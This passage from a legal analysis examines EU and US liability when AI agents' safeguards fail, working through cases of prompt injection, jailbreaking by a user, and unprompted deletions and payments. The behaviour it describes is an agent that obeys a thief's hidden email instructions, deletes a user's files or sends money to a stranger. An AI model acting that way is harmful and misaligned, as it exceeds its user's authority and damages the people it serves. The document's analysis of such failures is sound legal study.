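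The consumer might receive less if the photographs were gone for good, because family pictures have almost no market value and the Directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's survey updated in August 2026, reports that Germany's draft applied its general civil-law principles to such losses. Those principles mainly reserve such awards for injuries to the person, so a German court probably wouldn't award much for the sentimental value of a deleted album. If the loss caused her medically recognised psychological harm, that would count as personal injury.

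The €4,000 is probably outside the Directive. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The consumer's lawyer could argue that the money is property, but Article 6 requires damage or destruction, and the money still exists in somebody else's account. The lawyer could also argue that the payment corrupted data, since a bank balance is an entry in a database. But the bank's records accurately show a payment that took place, and the bank uses those records for professional purposes. *Agents IA* (2026), an analysis by the French trade publication ActuIA, also concludes that lost money falls outside the Directive. It notes that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses.

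The result could change if the consumer lost the same amount because the assistant deleted a file, such as the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing €4,000. The key is private data, and a court could treat the inaccessible money as a material loss resulting from the key's destruction.

The photography studio has no claim under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out a company, and Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes. Recital 22 extends that exclusion to data used for both private and professional purposes. A freelance photographer who uses some family pictures in her portfolio therefore can't claim for those pictures. She could claim for a damaged laptop used for both work and private life, because the exclusion for physical property is narrower.

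| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a consumer's private photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Sends a consumer's €4,000 to a stranger | Probably not, because it is pure economic loss |
| Commits its user to an expensive sponsorship, as in the Davos case | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Takes another customer's place in a fitness class | Probably not, because she suffers no injury or damage to her property or data |
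| Forwards private emails to a stranger | Not by itself, though data protection law may give a claim |
| Deletes a studio's client portraits | No, because they are professional data |
| Turns off a home's heating in winter, so that the pipes burst | Yes, because it is damage to property |

In the consumer's case, the Directive covers €1,500 of her €5,500 loss, or about 27%. For the vendor with 500 successful attacks a year, it would cover €750,000 of €2.75 million. Today's agents mostly handle messages, accounts and business software, so much of the harm they can do is lost money, leaked information and damage to companies. The Directive is much better suited to agents that control physical things such as heating, locks and vehicles.

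### When a failed safeguard is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular consumer expected. A vendor can't defeat a claim merely by showing that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, because people may be entitled to more safety than they have come to expect.

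Under Recital 31, a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" does not by itself rule out a defect. The court also considers how the vendor presented the product, so advertising can count against the vendor. If the vendor promised that customers could safely leave their files to the assistant, those customers may be entitled to expect greater safety.

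In the prompt injection case, the consumer was using the assistant as the vendor intended. Recital 32 confirms that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. The vendor's best defence is that its safeguard stops 99.5% of attacks and that nobody is entitled to perfect safety. The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate, and a court would have to judge the assistant as a whole. For the deleted photographs, the most important fact may be that the assistant could permanently delete a folder without asking the consumer. A 0.5% failure rate is much easier to defend if the vendor also keeps deleted files for a month.

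The jailbreak case depends on what use the vendor should have foreseen. Under Recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes due to a lack of concentration. People routinely reword requests that an AI system has refused, so five minutes of rewording by an impatient customer is probably foreseeable. Spending a weekend attacking the safeguard with specialised tools probably isn't, at least if the attacker is the one claiming compensation.

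Recital 32 is especially helpful to the consumer if the assistant deleted the photographs unprompted. Under that recital, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A vendor could object that the recital explains Article 7's reference to products that continue to learn or acquire features after launch, and that its model stopped learning before release. But the recital also bases liability on a broader expectation that manufacturers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, which applies equally to a model that has stopped learning. The court would still have to find that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, because unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself make a product defective.

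Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one later appears, so a new model's improved resistance to attack doesn't prove that the old one was defective. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All customers using one version of an assistant have essentially the same software, so one successful claim could help many others. The vendor will probably reply that the customers' settings and permissions differed.

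### The smoke-alarm clause

If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", Article 7 of the Directive also requires a court to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. The clause plainly covers a filter sold separately to screen what agents do. It is harder to apply to the consumer's assistant, because the assistant's purpose is to sort email and pay bills, and the safeguard is only one component.

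The vendor can point out that the Directive distinguishes products from components and that this clause mentions only products. Most complex products contain some part that exists to prevent damage, such as a car's brakes or a kettle's automatic switch. If every such part triggered the clause, it would apply to most complex products, and the words "very purpose" would do little to limit it.

The Directive's definition of a product includes software and items integrated into other items, so a classifier can remain a product after the vendor builds it into an assistant. Article 8 also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable. The Directive has no separate test for defects in components, so a court judging the classifier would have to apply the Article 7 test to the classifier itself, whose only purpose is to prevent damage.

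That reading is persuasive if the classifier is separate software, particularly if another company supplied it. It is much weaker for a trained refusal, because that is a tendency of the same model that writes the emails and chooses the payments. The clause could therefore apply to one kind of safeguard and not the other, even though both are meant to prevent the same deletion.

The answer may not change many cases. Even for a smoke alarm, a court would weigh failure as only one circumstance among several, and it can consider a failed safeguard as part of the assistant's design even without the clause. The clause would mainly give the failure more weight, making it harder for the vendor to dismiss one missed email as a normal error for a good classifier.

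### Who pays, and who can recover from whom

The vendor is liable as the assistant's manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on an agent someone else built is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA explains, so it can't send the consumer to the developer instead.

The vendor is also responsible for the rented model. Under Article 4, a digital service can be a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the vendor is responsible for that service if the vendor integrated it or agreed to its integration. This goes further than the European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which would probably leave a general-purpose rented model outside the vendor's product.

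The model provider is liable alongside the vendor if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. Article 11 gives the provider a defence if the defect was due to the assistant's design or to the vendor's instructions. This could be a strong defence in a prompt injection case, because the vendor let a model that could be deceived both read emails from strangers and delete files. The defence would be weaker if the provider had advertised the model for exactly that job, or had replaced it with one easier to deceive.

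If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable for the €1,500, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. A small company that supplies software for someone else's product can agree in advance with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek a contribution from it. This might protect a start-up that makes a classifier, but it doesn't affect the consumer's claim. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that Germany's explanation was that its contract law already allowed such agreements.

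If the vendor or provider is based outside the EU, as many are, the consumer can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If she can't identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor itself becomes liable if it names neither such a company nor its own supplier within a month. The same rule can apply to an app store if it presents the sale in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the store was providing the assistant.

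A business that substantially modifies an agent without the original manufacturer's consent, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Suppose a hotel buys an agent to help guests with their travel documents and retrains it so that it no longer refuses large deletions. If the agent wipes a guest's private files, the hotel could be liable as a manufacturer. The hotel can avoid liability if it proves that the damage came from a part of the agent that the modification didn't affect.

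### Thieves and careless customers

The thief's involvement doesn't reduce what the vendor owes for the photographs, even if nobody can find the thief. Article 13 rules out a reduction where a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The consumer still has to prove that the assistant was defective.

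A court may reduce or refuse a consumer's compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a victim who negligently failed to install an update. A consumer who jailbreaks the assistant until it deletes her photographs clearly risks a reduction, and the vendor may also blame her for having no backup.

If the photographs belonged to her sister, the sister would be the victim and the consumer who reworded the instructions would be a third party. The rewording could defeat a claim for the consumer's own photographs, but it shouldn't reduce the sister's compensation unless the sister was legally responsible for her.

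### Getting evidence and proving the claim

The consumer has the burden of proof, but most of the evidence is on the companies' servers. Under Article 9 of the Directive, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The malicious email and the empty photo folder should be enough for this. The vendor must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, subject to proportionality and the protection of trade secrets. She would want the classifier's score for the email, the threshold in force, the assistant's log and the vendor's own test results.

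A judge may not be able to interpret raw logs, so the evidence to be disclosed under recital 42 includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law expressly allowed courts to order such new documents, while Finland's allowed only orders about how a party presents existing evidence and ruled out enforcement by fines or bailiffs.

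A court must presume that the assistant was defective in any of three situations:

1. The vendor fails to disclose evidence as required.
2. The consumer shows that the assistant breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The second presumption will be of limited use until the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements apply in December 2027. Even after that, it may be of limited use for assistants available only through a website.

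The third presumption is intended for cases such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An assistant that deletes a photo folder without being told to might qualify. After a prompt injection, the vendor has more room to dispute the presumption, because the assistant followed an instruction, though not one from its owner.

If the case is so technical that the consumer still faces excessive difficulties proving it after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as sources of such difficulty. Separately, once a court has established a defect, it must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions.

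Businesses worry about how courts will apply the Directive's presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's progress report, says the European Justice Forum, a business group, has called for Commission guidance on them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding language than the Directive's "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether that conflicts with the Directive, which generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

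Even with these advantages, the consumer may not think €1,500 is worth a lawsuit. The Directive allows another person or organisation to claim on behalf of several victims where EU or national law permits it. Such a claim would make more sense if 500 customers lost files in the same way, since one set of disclosed test results could support all their claims. A victim normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product's launch.

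### Undiscoverable defects and missing updates

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence is unlikely to work for prompt injection, because security agencies and the companies themselves have published so much about it. The defence in Article 11 applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, which here is the assistant's tendency to obey emails like the thief's. The vendor therefore could not establish it just by arguing that nobody could have known the exact wording of the thief's email.

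The defence is more likely to succeed if an agent does something harmful that no researcher has seen before. Even then, the relevant knowledge includes anything discovered while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates. A vendor therefore can't rely on what was known at launch if experts discovered the problem a year before the consumer lost her photographs.

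Countries can restrict or abolish this defence in some circumstances. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that chose to keep it, some with exceptions, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft doesn't include it, so a manufacturer there would be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect probably arose after launch. Article 11 removes that defence if the cause was within the manufacturer's control and was either a software update or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If the vendor's own update switched off the deletion check, the vendor can't argue that the assistant was safe when the consumer first installed it.

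The Cyber Resilience Act, not the Directive, requires security updates. The Directive makes the vendor pay if a product becomes defective without them and causes damage. The vendor isn't liable on this basis if the consumer failed to install an available update, but a vendor that runs the assistant on its own servers can usually update it without the consumer's help. If no update reliably stops an attack, the vendor can't defend itself by showing that it tried, because the court will still consider whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

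### Open-source models

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as a commercial activity. If volunteers publish an agent, and the consumer runs it on her own computer and it deletes her photographs, she has no claim against them under the Directive.

If a vendor builds a volunteer-made model into a paid assistant, however, the vendor is liable under Recital 15 for defects in the model, while the volunteers remain exempt. The vendor saves the cost of renting a model but has no provider to share the loss with under the Directive. The consumer's claim against the vendor is as strong as it would be with a commercial model.

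It is less clear whether the exemption protects large companies that publish models free of charge. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, payment in money or personal data can make software commercial, but recital 14 doesn't directly address a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service. A court could treat that as commercial activity, since the Directive elsewhere covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business.

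Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Some "open" models may not qualify, because the company publishes only the weights or forbids certain uses. Weights are easier to fit into this Directive than into the Cyber Resilience Act. Even if they aren't software, they could count as a component, which can be any "tangible or intangible" item integrated into a product.

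### Which countries are ready

The consumer's rights will depend on where she lives, because each EU country must write the Directive into its national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

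The Bundestag has since passed Germany's new law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in the German technology news report *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, gives 9 December as its starting date. Austria is almost certain to be late. Januschewsky reports that consultation on its draft ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

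The consumer could lose her claim if her country is late in implementing the Directive. Under established EU case law, a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the old laws don't clearly treat software as a product or deleted files as damage. She might instead seek compensation from the state for its delay, but recovering her €1,500 that way would be slow.

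### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have supported national claims based on fault, such as negligence, without making anyone strictly liable. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused what its AI system did.

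The proposal would have applied to any damage that national law compensates, and businesses could have used it too. It might therefore have helped a little with the €4,000 and the studio's losses, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. But a household assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied, and the victim would still have had to prove fault.

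National law now decides those claims, and the Product Liability Directive expressly preserves rights based on contract, negligence and other grounds. Results can differ considerably between countries. French law can in principle compensate any kind of loss caused by fault, including purely financial loss. German negligence law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, and usually excludes purely financial loss. The consumer might therefore recover the €4,000 through a negligence claim in Paris but need a contract claim in Berlin.

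Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the proposal. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims, so it can't replace liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the proposal's withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

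Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home. The Product Liability Directive already covers that sort of harm, and from 9 December it will also cover physical damage from defective AI software. The case for a new law is stronger for losses that involve no physical damage, such as the missing €4,000. Van Sparrentak also wants liability for harm during testing and development. The Directive covers products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it anyway, because it is a company.

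## Reasonable care: negligence and design defect in US law

The United States has no counterpart to the Product Liability Directive. Liability for harm from AI agents depends mainly on state tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and which judges have largely developed case by case. If the consumer lived in California when a thief's hidden instructions made her assistant delete her photographs and send away €4,000, she could sue for negligence, a defective product, or both. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

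To win a negligence claim, the consumer must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

### Duty

The best-known ruling on an AI company's duty of care is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character A.I. chatbot app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on the app, died by suicide. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with him that would create a duty. The court applied a broader Florida rule, under which anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others has a duty of care if they can control that risk. It noted that the complaint was full of allegations that the defendants knew the app's dangers.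 The court decided only that the claim could proceed, because at that stage it had to assume that the alleged facts were true.

An agent vendor seems to meet that test, because it controls the assistant's permissions and knows that hidden instructions sometimes work. The model provider has less control, but it can foresee that vendors will build email agents on its model.

Companies are contesting this element in other cases. A widow has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An agent vendor could make the same argument about the thief's email.

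Abungu (2026) proposes that in negligence cases involving autonomous agents, courts use clear general rules that favour plaintiffs to decide whether a duty of care exists. Courts would consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and causation, where they could still keep liability from becoming too broad. Under this approach, it would be enough to establish a duty that outsiders can foreseeably deceive agents that read email.

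### Breach and the Hand formula

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would in its position. Judge Learned Hand put this idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board to look after it. Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

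where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the relevant P is the reduction in probability.

The vendor with 100,000 customers has about 500 successful attacks a year, and at €4,000 each, the stolen transfers total €2 million. Suppose the assistant could ask users to confirm each transfer, and customers would then catch 400 of the 500 thefts, preventing €1.6 million of expected loss. Suppose also that this step would cost €500,000 a year, including the time and patience of customers who have to approve their ordinary bills. Because the step would cost less than the loss it prevents, leaving it out is negligent. The vendor would be saving €5 per customer by exposing each one to an extra 0.4% chance of losing €4,000, an expected loss of €16.

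The answer changes if customers approve requests without reading them. If they catch only 100 thefts, the step prevents €400,000 of loss and costs more than it saves. It breaks even at 125 thefts, a quarter of the total. A court would therefore need evidence of how customers respond to the prompts.

The formula also limits how much care a vendor owes. Suppose the vendor has installed the confirmation step and could prevent the remaining €400,000 of losses by having staff telephone customers before every payment, at a cost of €3 million a year. The vendor could reasonably decline to do this, and the 100 customers who still lose money would have no negligence claim based on the lack of calls, even though the vendor knew that some customers would still be robbed.

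Real cases are less exact. Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done, without mentioning the formula, and both sides would dispute the figures. The vendor might also show that few competitors ask for confirmation. Common practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry didn't provide them.

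### A safeguard known to be fallible

The vendor will argue that it showed care by paying for a classifier that stops 99.5% of attacks, and the consumer will use the same test results to prove that the vendor knew about the other 0.5%. The classifier makes the product safer, and the vendor deserves credit for that when a court assesses breach. But the vendor's knowledge makes it harder to deny a duty, and the consumer can use the measured failure rate as a value for P when she argues that the vendor should have done more.

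The most important factor is how the vendor dealt with the attacks it expected the classifier to miss. The known failure rate suggests careful planning if the vendor capped payments and kept deleted files for a month. If the vendor instead relied on the classifier and gave the assistant unrestricted access to the bank account, the same rate suggests that it accepted a danger it could have easily reduced. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make the related proposal that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care taken by the people behind it.

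Using test results this way gives vendors a reason not to test, since a vendor that never measures its failure rate has no embarrassing number to disclose. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and revealing new risks. Courts could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating inadequate testing as a breach in itself, which is easier to justify now that several companies publish results.

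In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. If the vendor added a confirmation step the day after the consumer's loss, she generally couldn't use that change to prove either one. The rule doesn't exclude a test report written before the loss.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a more specific duty for developers of agents, the "Reasonable Agent Standard". It has four requirements:

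1. Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or financially significant, the agent describes what it plans to do and obtains confirmation.
2. When people may rely on its recommendations, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long or sensitive tasks, the agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The company that controls the records keeps tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals.

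The consumer's vendor would fail the first requirement because its assistant sent €4,000 to a stranger without asking. If the vendor also kept poor logs, a court could count the missing records against it. A user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode might share the fault, but Yao would not treat one general permission as consent to every legally significant act.

An advantage of the standard is that a court can check whether these features exist without deciding whether a model's output was reasonable. The features are also feasible. Yao points out that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex already require approval for some technical operations, though not necessarily when an action has serious legal or financial consequences.

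The main objection is that a feature can exist without working. Yao acknowledges that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they stop paying attention, and that researchers still need to test the standard. A deceived assistant might also describe the theft as the plumber's bill. To prevent this, the software should show the user the payee and amount from the payment order itself, not from the model's description. The standard would therefore work better as a list of evidence than as a complete definition of care. A missing confirmation step could be strong evidence of negligence, but a vendor shouldn't escape liability by adding one that its own data shows customers ignore.

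### Causation and proof

The consumer must next show that she would probably have avoided the loss if the vendor had taken reasonable care. This is fairly easy when the bypassed check is a confirmation step, because she can credibly say that she would have refused if the screen had shown a stranger's name and €4,000.

Causation is harder to prove if she argues that the vendor should have used a better classifier. Even if an improved version would have stopped 40% of the attacks that got through, that figure alone doesn't show that it would probably have stopped hers. She would need the logs, or a test of the improved classifier on the thief's email. If she argues instead that the threshold was too lax, the log might be enough. An email that scored 0.78 would have got past a threshold of 0.80 but not one of 0.75.

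She must also prove proximate cause, meaning that the loss was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the vendor's carelessness. The vendor may argue that the thief's deliberate crime relieves it of responsibility, but that argument is weak if the missing precaution was meant to stop such crimes.

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. If an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data, according to Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios. Ramakrishnan would extend this reasoning to AI models, so that a plaintiff could take the question of breach to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness if the model clearly malfunctioned. Like the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions, this rule would help the consumer more after an unprompted deletion than after a prompt injection.

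### Damage and the economic loss rule

A negligence claim for the €4,000 may fail at the last element because of the economic loss rule, which often bars recovery for pure economic loss, however careless the defendant was. Courts give two main reasons. People who deal with each other can allocate financial risks by contract, and the financial losses from a single mistake can spread through an economy almost without limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away.

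Under the rule, a court could accept that a reasonable vendor would have installed the confirmation step and still reject the customers' negligence claims, because the €1.6 million that makes the step worthwhile is all stolen money. The customers would then have to rely on contract or consumer law against the vendor, and would probably have no claim against the model provider.

Courts make exceptions, especially where the parties have a special relationship. The consumer could argue that a company whose product manages her bank account resembles a bookkeeper, who may owe clients a duty to protect their finances. The vendor would answer that it sold her software and never agreed to act as her adviser. Her claim for the €1,500 is somewhat stronger because the attack destroyed something she owned, but courts have disagreed about whether electronic data counts as property for this purpose.

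Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". If a human sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the human for fraud. If a negligently developed AI sales agent does the same, the customer cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, and the developer may owe no duty to protect the customer's money. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. An alternative would be a duty based on clear expectations of safe behaviour.

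The two versions would help different victims. The customer bumped by an agent that hacked a gym's booking system could rely on the first, because the hacking would probably be a crime if a human did it. The consumer whose assistant was deceived into paying a stranger would do better with the duty based on expectations. A human assistant fooled by a forged letter would usually not be a criminal, but people reasonably expect an assistant not to pay strangers because of an emailed instruction.

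### Design defect and the safer alternative

US product liability law covers three kinds of defect: faulty manufacture, inadequate warnings and unsafe design. A bypassed safeguard is usually a question of design, because every customer with the same version has the same weakness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes California's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, which other states usually call risk-utility, a court compares the design's benefits with its risks and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and affordable.

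The consumer-expectations test suits accidents that ordinary people can judge from experience. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents suing OpenAI in *Raine* over their teenage son's suicide rely on this test. The consumer could argue that nobody expects an email assistant to give money to a thief. The vendor would respond that ordinary users have no settled idea of how well a model should resist hidden instructions, and that the court should apply the risk-utility test instead.

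The risk-utility test brings product liability close to negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* traces this change to the Third Restatement of 1998, an influential guide for judges published by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. California is more favourable to plaintiffs because, once the consumer shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

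A fixed permission limit is probably the best alternative design she could offer. It doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so she can show how it would have worked without competing expert testimony about the classifier. The terms of the limit matter, because €200 for new payees would have stopped most of the theft but €5,000 per transfer wouldn't have stopped it. For the photographs, the alternative could be a 30-day delay before permanent deletion.

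The vendor's best reply is that the limit would make the assistant a different product. That is persuasive if the proposed design removes all payments, since many customers bought the assistant to pay their bills. It is much weaker if the assistant would still pay known suppliers automatically and ask only before paying anyone else. If the assistant instead had to wait before erasing deleted files, few customers would notice, except those who need to immediately free up storage or remove sensitive material.

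### Is AI software a product?

These tests apply only if the assistant is a product, and software has never clearly qualified as one. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, but includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough. Companies that run software online often argue that they provide a service, which would leave plaintiffs to rely on a negligence claim.

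In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Missing safeguards could therefore support a product claim even though the immediate harm came through conversation. The court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

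The distinction should help people harmed by agents. Garcia's lawyers had to separate the app's design from what its characters told her son. A claim over a folder an agent deleted or a transfer it made is simpler because it concerns an action. The same is true under the EU directive, which does not cover information.

*Garcia* is a limited precedent. The court later refused to certify its ruling for an early appeal, as the National Law Review notes, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any decision on the merits. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending product liability to standalone AI systems, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The order's wording goes further than Mondaq suggests, but it came from one trial court applying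 Florida law to unproven allegations.

California courts have disagreed on much the same question in social media cases, where they have had to decide whether platforms are products or services. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the trial court dismissed the product liability claims because it considered the platforms services. The case still went ahead in negligence, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. In *Neville v. Snap*, another court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog sides with the plaintiffs, arguing that a company that supplies identical features to millions of people resembles a manufacturer more than a doctor or lawyer advising one client.

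A California judge has grouped *Raine* with other lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026), but the name doesn't mean the judge has decided that ChatGPT is a product. A federal judge didn't decide that question either when he let a separate wrongful death suit proceed in April 2026. His ruling concerned overlap with the state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In 2026, Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

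Even a claimant who won on that question might not recover the €4,000, because strict product liability traditionally excludes pure economic loss too. Product liability also depends on commercial supply, so Ramakrishnan expects it not to cover many cases involving stolen models, free open-source releases and agents that developers use only internally.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Ryan Calo predicts that courts will require proof of negligence if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then bear losses that reasonable care can't prevent. Calo still thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security, Axios reports. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne argues that if care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders, companies and users must consider whether negligence is an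 adequate framework.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, an activity for which courts impose strict liability. A careful blasting company still pays if debris hits a neighbour's house, because some danger remains after every precaution. Porcaro sees the same problem in advanced models that can attack computer systems, because their guardrails will always be imperfect. Strict liability would also spare jurors from deciding what counts as reasonable care in cutting-edge research.

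An essay in Noema points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth taking in such a large vehicle. In a negligence case against an AI company, a court would probably examine the company's precautions in the same way, without asking whether it should have released the system at all. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that question itself, because it pays for the harm whether or not it was careful.

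The vendor's figures show the difference. Under either rule, it gains by spending €500,000 on confirmation if it would otherwise have to pay an extra €1.6 million in compensation. Under negligence, its customers then bear the remaining €400,000 of losses. Under strict liability, the vendor bears them, so offering payments costs it €900,000 a year in total. If the payment feature brings in €700,000, the vendor would keep it under negligence and drop it under strict liability. (This assumes that the law compensates stolen money, which the economic loss rule often prevents.)

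Dropping the feature might be right if the feature causes more harm than good. But Ramakrishnan objects that a developer doesn't collect all the benefits its models bring to other people. If it must pay for all the harm, it may withhold capabilities valuable to society. This objection is stronger for a model that helps many companies find their own security flaws than for a bill-paying assistant, whose benefits go mostly to customers who can pay for them.

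The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when the design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. Its model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't help a consumer who has lost €5,500. Courts could also address the lack of evidence without abandoning negligence, by ordering disclosure or adopting Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

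Under current law, the dynamite rule is unlikely to apply to a household assistant. The Third Restatement reserves that rule for uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally applied it only to injuries and property damage, but thinks they could extend it to financial loss and stolen data. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule for all AI and would choose between negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation according to the use and the harm. On that approach, strict liability is easiest to defend for a model that can break into other organisations' systems, because its victims may never have chosen to deal with AI and often can't protect themselves.

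## Misuse and attack: when the person who got past the check carries the blame

A company sued over a bypassed safeguard can point to the person who bypassed it. The defence has three premises:

1. The company installed a safeguard against this kind of harm.
2. Someone deliberately defeated the safeguard.
3. A deliberate later act breaks the causal chain between the company's conduct and the harm.

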